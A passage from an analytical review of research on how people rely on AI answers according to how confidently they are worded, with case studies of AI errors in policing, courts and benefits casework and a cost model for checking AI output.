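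The researchers also examined how models word their answers in the same four languages and Mandarin. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and told them to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty. GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance experiment because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

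Multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strong openings that people relied on gives what Rathi and colleagues call the overreliance risk. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Language | Strong answers that were wrong | Strong openings relied on | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
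| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, using weak expressions in 59% of its answers. But the Japanese speakers relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English, as one would expect in a language where hedging is often polite or habitual. The researchers conclude that the extra hedging does not protect Japanese readers, but their risk figure can't establish this. It covers only strongly worded answers, without accounting for how rarely GPT-4o gave them in Japanese, and it combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions.

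The experiment used only five strong and five weak openings in each language, so some differences between languages may come from the phrases chosen. Participants responded to doubt, but they never saw an answer, so they might not respond the same way after reading a fluent and detailed explanation.

### Showing people the model's confidence

Sun and colleagues, who found that models were much more overconfident than people on yes-or-no questions, also tested how a model's answers affect people. Participants answered a question and stated their confidence, then could revise both. Before revising, one group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, another saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new.

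Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it also made them more overconfident. Their overconfidence had been about 4 points. It rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the confidence as well did not significantly improve accuracy.

This looks like a defeat for the view that people should see a model's confidence. The results look different once they are divided by how confident the model was. Adding the changes in overconfidence and accuracy gives the change in people's own confidence. All the figures in the table are percentage points relative to the control group:

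| What people saw | Model's confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in overconfidence | Change in people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80–90% | −3.3 | +13.3 | +10.0 |
| Answer only | Above 90% | +10.3 | −0.5 | +9.8 |
| Answer and confidence | 80–90% | −2.8 | +16.0 | +13.2 |
| Answer and confidence | Above 90% | +12.5 | +4.1 | +16.6 |

People who saw only the answer became about 10 points more confident whether the model was fairly sure or very sure. They evidently couldn't tell these answers apart, although the less confident ones, if anything, made them slightly less accurate. Among those who also saw the model's confidence, their own confidence rose 3.4 points more with very confident answers than with fairly confident ones. This difference is in the right direction but small, and it is uncertain because most of the estimates behind it have standard errors of about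 2 points.

People had little reason to respond more strongly, because 85% and 95% both sound reliable. GPT-4o and o1 were right less than half the time when they stated 85% confidence, according to the lines Sun and colleagues fitted. A reader who believed that figure would have trusted answers that were more likely wrong than right. The experiment therefore shows that inflated confidence figures can do harm, but it can't show that people would ignore accurate ones.

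The gains in accuracy and confidence came almost entirely from answers that people had been unsure about, so people did not defer to the model regardless of their own views. When they had been unsure, seeing the model's answer and confidence raised their accuracy by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. Both measures barely changed when people's own confidence had been above the median. People and models tended to be unsure about different questions, which helped because the model's answers were usually of average quality when people needed them.

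*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes other experiments in which people adopted the confidence they read. In one by Li and colleagues, participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and it stayed high after they stopped using the system. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. People can also rely too little on AI. Koch reports that in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

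### Advice that is wrong by design

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports evidence for deference from five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could get advice from an AI model, and everyone could decline to answer.

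The researchers deliberately used wrong advice to separate deference from sensible delegation, since following good advice is usually reasonable. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. From the second experiment onwards, they showed answers that the model had given earlier, all stated without any sign of doubt. One answer was that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is yellow with black patterns.

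In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% of the time, while people who could consult the model did so 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the model's advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

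| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

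When no money was at stake, accuracy across the three experiments was 27.5% for people without AI and 9.2% for people with it. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures alongside the fall from 44% to 3%, which comes from a different experiment.

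The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researchers decided how good the advice would be. Someone who copied all 18 prepared answers would have got only one or two right under the scoring rules (6% to 11%). Participants with AI scored about as expected for people who usually followed the advice. However, people without AI answered fewer questions but got more of them right, which shows that some people with AI gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

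Marcoccia and colleagues cite research finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Koch describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had.

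Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. Their data don't require this explanation. With 10 cents to win or lose, someone whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right can expect to earn, in cents,

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Answering therefore pays whenever $p$ is above 0.5. In Study 2, people who had AI advice and money at stake gave an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates they could expect to gain nearly 5 cents a question. They lost about 6 cents a question instead, because 81% of their answers were wrong. Answering was sensible given their confidence, but they were too confident. They had little reason to suspect the advice, which read as if it came from a chatbot that is usually right. Several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tested them.

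People were also more careful when mistakes cost them money. They asked for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3, declined to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, and were right more often in all three studies. The researchers had predicted that money would have less effect on people's willingness to decline when AI was involved, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. They note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right. If it did, that would often be good.

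### Estimating one's own score

Relying on AI may also change how people judge their own performance. For *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every problem. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right but actually got 13.0. The 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.5.

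The researchers conclude that AI removes the Dunning–Kruger effect, and that people at every level overestimate themselves. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from a Finnish research institute, one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, says that "the DKE vanishes". The averages for each group show that it doesn't vanish in the usual sense:

| Group by score | People | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimate |
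|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

Overestimation still falls steadily as scores rise, and the difference between the lowest and highest groups is statistically significant. The pattern is weaker than in Kruger and Dunning's test of logical reasoning, where the top quarter underestimated their scores.

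The claim that the effect disappeared comes from a statistical model. In this model, a person with skill $\theta$ has an expected score of $\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion, and expects to score

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + \beta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a bias shared by everyone in the group and $\sigma$ measures how noisy people's self-knowledge is. The researchers say there is a Dunning–Kruger effect only if $\beta$ is above 0 and $\sigma$ is above 1. They estimated $\sigma$ at 1.78 for Jansen's participants and 1.01 for people using ChatGPT, who had a $\beta$ of 0.45.

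Under the second set of values, someone who gets 50% right expects 67%, an overestimate of 17 points, and someone who gets 80% right expects 90%, an overestimate of 10. Even the model that supposedly shows no Dunning–Kruger effect therefore predicts that weaker performers overestimate more. A bias shared by the whole group is enough to produce this, because strong performers have less room to overestimate. The second set of values removes the extra noise that made strong performers underestimate themselves under Jansen's values, where someone who gets 80% right expects only 73%.

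A second study, with 452 people, also casts doubt on the idea that AI made people worse at judging themselves. This time Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates and recruited their own comparison group. People with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right and estimated 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6, so the two groups overestimated by similar amounts (3.8 and 3.9). ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and estimates by 3.5, which means people accounted for almost all the help they received. Their confidence in individual answers was also about equally informative, with an AUROC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it.

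The lowest scorers again overestimated more than the highest scorers in both groups, though the difference was smaller with ChatGPT. The estimate of $\sigma$ for ChatGPT users was 1.13, but the data are compatible with values from 0.93 to 1.36, so the study can't rule out some extra noise.

These results don't show how AI affects people of different skill levels, because the researchers sorted participants by their scores with ChatGPT and never tested them without it. Scores bunched around 14, close to the 13.65 that ChatGPT averaged on its own, so the lowest "quarter" in the table contains 45% of the participants. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. For them, estimating their own score largely meant estimating ChatGPT's. Participants overestimated that too, predicting on average that it would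 get 17.7 right on its own.

In both studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, and Welsch also says that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. The correlation was only about 0.2, which explains around 4% of the variation. The researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire, so people who overrate themselves in general may also have overrated their knowledge of AI.

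Koch relies on this work to argue that AI improves people's output while making them worse at judging their own performance. The second study supports the claim about output but not the claim about judgement. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 2026 experiment, also found no sign that AI makes people overrate themselves. In it, 704 learners predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Learners who had used AI underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions and those who had not by 0.93, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all the groups.

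People could still misjudge what they can do alone if they went by their results with AI. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but students given the tutor then did 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

Only two of these studies varied how much doubt people read while keeping everything else the same, and people responded to the doubt in both. This supports the first view's premise that people notice doubt, though Steyvers and colleagues found no improvement in people's decisions. The results of Sun and colleagues also fit this view, because people who follow an inflated confidence figure should become more overconfident. On the film questions, people deferred strongly to advice that expressed no doubt, which both views predict.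 The Aalto study supports neither view, because it did not vary how much confidence ChatGPT expressed. The claim that people defer even to an answer that expresses serious doubt therefore remains largely untested.

To test whether people follow a model's confidence or defer to it regardless, researchers would first need a model that is well calibrated on the test questions. Participants would answer each question alone and then see the model's answer. They could keep their own answer, switch, say "I don't know" or pay a small fee to look up the answer. Steyvers and colleagues did not offer the last two options, which may be why better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers did not lead to better decisions.

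The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One would see plain answers, another would see answers worded to match the model's confidence, and the third would see the same mix of firm and hedged phrases attached to answers at random. The third group is needed because hedging might simply make people more suspicious of every answer. If people follow the model's confidence, those who see matched wording should accept fewer wrong answers than those who see plain answers, and almost as many right ones. With random wording, acceptance should fall about equally for right and wrong answers. If people defer regardless, all three groups should accept about the same share of wrong answers.

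The experiment should include one set of questions that the model usually gets right and another that it usually gets wrong, because the film questions covered only the second case. It should also run over several sessions and tell participants afterwards which answers were right, because people who have spent years reading confident answers may need time to learn that a model is more likely to be wrong when it says "I'm not sure".

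## What happens when officials rely on confident AI answers

When an official trusts a wrong AI answer, the harm usually falls on someone else, such as a family that goes without benefits or a defendant who loses a case, whereas people who trust a wrong answer in an experiment usually lose a few cents. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, chairman Chuck Grassley argues that US federal judges should meet a higher standard of accuracy than lawyers because judges' rulings bind the people before them.

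Officials also often don't find out whether an answer was right. If a benefits officer wrongly turns down a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, the case looks the same in the files as a correct refusal. An officer who hears only about errors that people challenge could overrate a model for years.

Most officials have to give reasons for their decisions, and other people can check those reasons. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that this catches only some errors. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the case exists. But if a draft leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research.

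In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said the AI tools in two legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, had given plausible answers that cited cases for principles the cases didn't contain.

Officials may be more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for visible officials such as judges. It also cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and officials often face both.

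### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official who checks most advice may still accept some of it too easily. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc define selective adherence as following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. They tested for this separately from automation bias in three Dutch experiments published in 2023.

Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They expected people with automation bias to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but they found no sign of this in the first or second experiment.

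The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. An unbiased algorithm could therefore still contribute to discrimination if people accept its negative predictions more readily for some groups than for others.

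For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The experiment came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Some participants may also have tried not to look prejudiced in a study, so it is hard to know how they would decide real cases, or how civil servants elsewhere would.

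The finding on automation bias is limited because people who defer equally to an algorithm and an expert can still rely too much on both. Participants also saw only a prediction, whereas a language model can write a persuasive explanation to go with it.

### Knowledge of AI and military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use AI advice in a national security task. Their participants were 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively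 tested or still undergoing testing.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They call this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about AI think they understand it and trust it too much.

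The curve doesn't directly support that explanation, because the background score doesn't measure how well people thought they understood AI. Changing an answer isn't necessarily over-reliance either, since the advice was right in a random share of cases. Few participants were real experts. Only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the low figure at the top of the scale comes from a small group.

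Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In a separate analysis of trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

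Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The cadets were still more careful when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the public had taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and most of them lived outside the United States.

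The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure looks wrong because about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice. Cadets who got 77% right in practice can hardly have disagreed with it that often. The count probably includes trials in which someone's first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it.

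Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of well-placed trust. Trained users who respond to evidence of reliability may be more affected than others when that evidence is misleading.

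### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The best evidence on language models comes from a study of people who work alongside officials. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles for *LLMs in social services*. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, while government staff decide whether applicants qualify. A wrong answer from a caseworker could still lead someone to report their income incorrectly or not apply at all.

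Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers asked them not to use outside tools. Ninety-four of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Experts had checked all the suggestions in advance, so the researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

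Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73%) got 57%, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100%) got 76%. The benefit hid a large cost on individual questions. The next table covers 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Right, no suggestion | Right, correct suggestion | Right, wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
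|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. If a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by $g$ and a wrong one lowers it by $l$, a chatbot that is right with probability $a$ changes their accuracy on average by

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

This is above zero only if $a > l/(g+l)$. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds 10.4 points and a wrong one takes away 45.3, so the chatbot has to be right more than 81% of the time to help overall. On hard questions, wrong suggestions do little harm, so even a poor chatbot helps. The 81% figure is rough because it is based on only four easy questions. A real chatbot would probably also do better on easy questions than on hard ones.

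Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality. As a result, they followed some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they rejected many of its suggestions.

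This experiment did not vary how confident the suggestions sounded, and it prevented caseworkers from looking up the rules, which they can do at work. Over a third of them failed a demanding attention check, though Gosciak and colleagues think this may reflect normal working conditions. Following the chatbot was often sensible, since even the least accurate version was slightly more accurate than an average caseworker alone. But caseworkers also followed it on questions they would have got right themselves.

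Current models are accurate enough to help with such questions but still make many mistakes. The best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 459 questions about SNAP, gets 77% right. The chatbot that inspired the caseworker experiment got 85% of a sample of multiple-choice questions right, and 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words.

### A football match that never took place

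Official records show in more detail how a false statement can get through a public body. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is the fullest official account. Andy Cooke heads the police inspectorate for England and Wales, and his staff reviewed about 200 documents and held 20 interviews.

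The police gave their advice to a safety advisory group, which helps the city council with the safety of large events. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. This caused a public outcry, and the group's chair asked the police for a written report on the evidence behind their risk assessment. The group planned to use the report to reconsider the matter on 24 October.

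One of the commanders planning the police operation wrote the report, which stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek team Olympiacos that day, according to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report*. A police interviewee told the inspectors that the statement came from a search with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and called it a hallucination. Cooke's letter doesn't include the wording of the search or Copilot's answer, and Microsoft told Gizmodo that it couldn't reproduce the error.

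Checking a fixture list would have exposed the mistake, but the force did not properly validate the report. Some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Senior officers appear to have approved it anyway.

The *Sunday Times* questioned the accuracy of the leaked report on 23 November. When MPs then asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the false match had come from, he said the force did not use AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He repeated on 6 January 2026 that the force had not used AI for the report, but within days he wrote to MPs to correct this and apologise. In the letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he said he had learned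 about Copilot while preparing the force's response to the inspectorate.

OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the ban to false information from Copilot, but the dates don't support this. The safety group gave its advice eight days before it received the report, and the police briefing it heard on the day of its advice did not include the report's inaccuracies. However, Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were on the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend, so the false match may have had some influence.

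The error about the match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists from the report, and Cooke links none of the others to AI. The report said, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the police who wrote the report, who expected trouble from the fans and overstated the evidence for it. This resembles selective adherence, because people are less likely to check a claim that fits what they already believe. But Cooke doesn't say whether confirmation bias explains why nobody checked the match.

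### Two withdrawn court orders

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 after their staff used AI. In New Jersey, a law student interning for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research in a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. On 30 June the court published an opinion that drew on this research. Grassley (2025), a letter to the judge, lists the mistakes that the defendants' lawyers reported on 22 July. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some cases.

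Neals (2025), a letter to the head of the courts' administrative office, describes the published document as an early draft filed by mistake. Drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but this one did not. Judge Neals had already prohibited the use of AI for research and drafting, though not in writing, and the intern had not disclosed using it. The judge withdrew the opinion after verifying the errors, more than three weeks after it was published.

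In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order from public documents in the case. The order, issued on 20 July, temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity programmes in public schools. Its errors came to light when the defendants asked the court to clarify or correct it, and the court replaced it with a new version on 23 July. According to FedScoop, the errors in the two judges' orders included misquotes and references to people or organisations that were not parties to the cases.

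Wingate (2025) also explains that an early draft had not gone through the usual review, and blames "a lapse in human oversight". He maintains that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. Even so, a document that nobody had properly checked suspended a state law for three days.

In both courts, the intern or clerk relied on the AI tool, and the judge relied on a review that had not taken place. The losing side's lawyers found the errors because they had a reason to read the rulings closely and knew what their clients had said. Someone who loses benefits because of a similar mistake may have no lawyer to find it, and may not know that AI was involved. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police footage, identifies this as the first thing people need to know before they can contest an AI-generated claim.

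### Whether confident wording caused the reliance

None of these records shows that an official believed an answer because it sounded sure. Cooke and the two judges describe missing checks, but they don't quote the AI tools' answers in their letters. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report on experiments with benefit rules, warns that chatbots often risk giving incorrect information in a confident tone, but that warning is about the answers, not what officials do with them.

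A hedged answer might have led the officer or the clerk to check. But it might have made no difference to anyone else, because a doubt can disappear when someone copies a claim into an official document. Members of the safety group never saw Copilot's answer, only a police report that stated the match as a fact. The police's own confidence did matter in Birmingham. Cooke found that the police had argued so forcefully for excluding the fans that the group had little choice but to agree.

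The cases also can't show how often AI fails in official work, because none of the records gives the total number of documents for which officials used it. Three published documents with AI errors would be a far worse record out of a hundred than out of a million. The known cases are a biased sample too. Invented matches and quotations are easy to prove false once someone looks, while a ruling that misses a relevant precedent may never attract attention. The most common AI errors in public work could therefore be quite different from the best-known ones.

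Gosciak and colleagues measured how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, but they used artificial suggestions in an experiment that had no consequences for clients. The evidence that the wording of an answer itself affects how much people rely on it still comes from experiments with the general public rather than officials.

### Gains from AI in public work

Officials also make mistakes without AI. The hard questions in the caseworker experiment came from records of errors in real SNAP cases that government staff with more specialised training had handled. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites studies in which irrelevant numbers, hindsight and the ethnicity of the people involved influenced judges' decisions. Asylum and immigration judges differ enormously in their decisions even when courts assign cases at random. Some also appear to commit the gambler's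 fallacy, becoming less likely to decide a case one way after deciding the previous one that way.

A model may avoid some of these mistakes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which is legally irrelevant but influenced the judges. Students in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o. The study used only one simulated case, and it doesn't show whether a model could find the right precedents by itself or whether judges would decide better with its help.

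There is direct evidence that caseworkers do better with a chatbot. Suggestions raised their scores by an average of 21 percentage points across all levels of chatbot accuracy, and by 24 points when the chatbot was 80% to 93% accurate. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average improvement at 40%, apparently as a share of the original score. It also describes a 14-week trial in Los Angeles in which caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that newer staff benefited most, but some of these researchers work for Nava, the company that built the chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues found only a weak relationship between experience and accuracy.

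A chatbot can raise caseworkers' average accuracy and still leave some clients worse off. If it is right 85% of the time, many people with complicated cases would get correct advice they would otherwise have missed, but some people with simple cases would get wrong advice from a caseworker who would have answered correctly alone. An office that looks only at its overall accuracy won't notice these new errors.

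Police forces have mainly looked for time savings. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers tested a system that drafts reports from speech recordings and estimated that it saved them 22 minutes a report, or 42% of the usual writing time. They rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5, but officers can rate a fluent draft highly even if it contains errors they don't notice.

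*From Weapons to Events* criticises AI tools for police footage because their evaluations have measured acceptance and time saved, but not whether the output matches the evidence. The paper warns that a system could attribute someone else's threats to a suspect, or describe force that an officer did not use. In its own tests, performance was poor on recordings with shouting or crowds, with F1 scores between 38 and 50 out of 100. The F1 score falls when a system misses events or reports ones that did not happen. Protest recordings often have this kind of noise, and police and protesters are likely to dispute what they contain.

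## How an office can match its reliance to a model's accuracy

A quick check would have caught the invented football match in Birmingham, but checking every AI answer could take as long as doing the work without AI. An office therefore has to decide which answers to check and how.

### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose that checking an answer costs $k$, an undetected error costs $L$, and the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Leaving it unchecked costs $(1-p)L$ on average. If a check always finds the error, the office should leave an answer unchecked only when

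$$(1-p)L < k, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

If a check costs £10 and an error costs £400, skipping the check saves money only if the answer has a better than 97.5% chance of being right. An unchecked answer with a 95% chance of being right costs £20 on average, twice the price of the check.

The cost of an error has to include the harm to the person affected. An office that counts only its own costs will check too little, because a family wrongly refused benefits may lose far more than the office spends on correcting the mistake. If the error costs £2,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%. Some harms are hard to price, but the formula can also show what price an office's current practice implies. An office that skips a £10 check on answers that are right 90% of the time is treating each error as if it cost less than £100.

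An office can't use the model's own confidence as $p$. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, events that the model gave a 93% chance happened only 70% of the time. At that accuracy, an unchecked answer would cost £120 on average.

The same confidence threshold can send very different shares of a model's labels to human review, depending on how an office sets up the model. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the prompt and output format. All eight matched human coders' labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. Yorke then applied a rule that sent a label to a person if the model's probability score was below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight versions.

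With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the labels, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coding. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched. The software may have caused part of this difference, because it sometimes read the score from a token before the final answer. Some mismatches are also reasonable readings rather than errors. For example, the human coders put a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the set-ups put it under social welfare. But every set-up whose results Yorke gives in detail would have badly misled an office that read 0.99 as a 99% chance of being right.

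### Testing the model on the office's own cases

A confidence score can help an office pick out answers that might be safe to leave unchecked. To estimate the error rate among them, the office can draw a random sample, have experienced staff work out the right answers without seeing the model's, and count the model's mistakes.

An office that checks about 120 cases and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%. If the true error rate were 2.5%, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases would be $0.975^n$, which falls below 5% at 119 cases.

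This is a strict test, and many good tools would fail it. A tool that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 30% chance of getting through 119 cases without an error. A larger sample can allow an error or two and still give the same assurance:

| Cases checked | Errors allowed | Cost at £10 a check | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0 | £1,190 | 30% |
| 188 | 1 | £1,880 | 44% |
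| 250 | 2 | £2,500 | 54% |

The office has to choose the sample size in advance. If it starts with 119 cases and adds more whenever the tool fails, a bad tool gets several chances to pass. An office that already checks everything can collect the sample with little extra work. But the test may be impractical where errors are very expensive. A 99.5% threshold requires 598 cases without an error, so a small office may do better to keep checking every answer.

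The sample also has to resemble the real caseload. The confidence thresholds that Du and colleagues set in English were less reliable in Tamil, so an office that serves speakers of both languages needs a separate sample for each. Leaving out awkward cases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since all eight gave the same label to 191 questions for which the human coders had chosen a different one.

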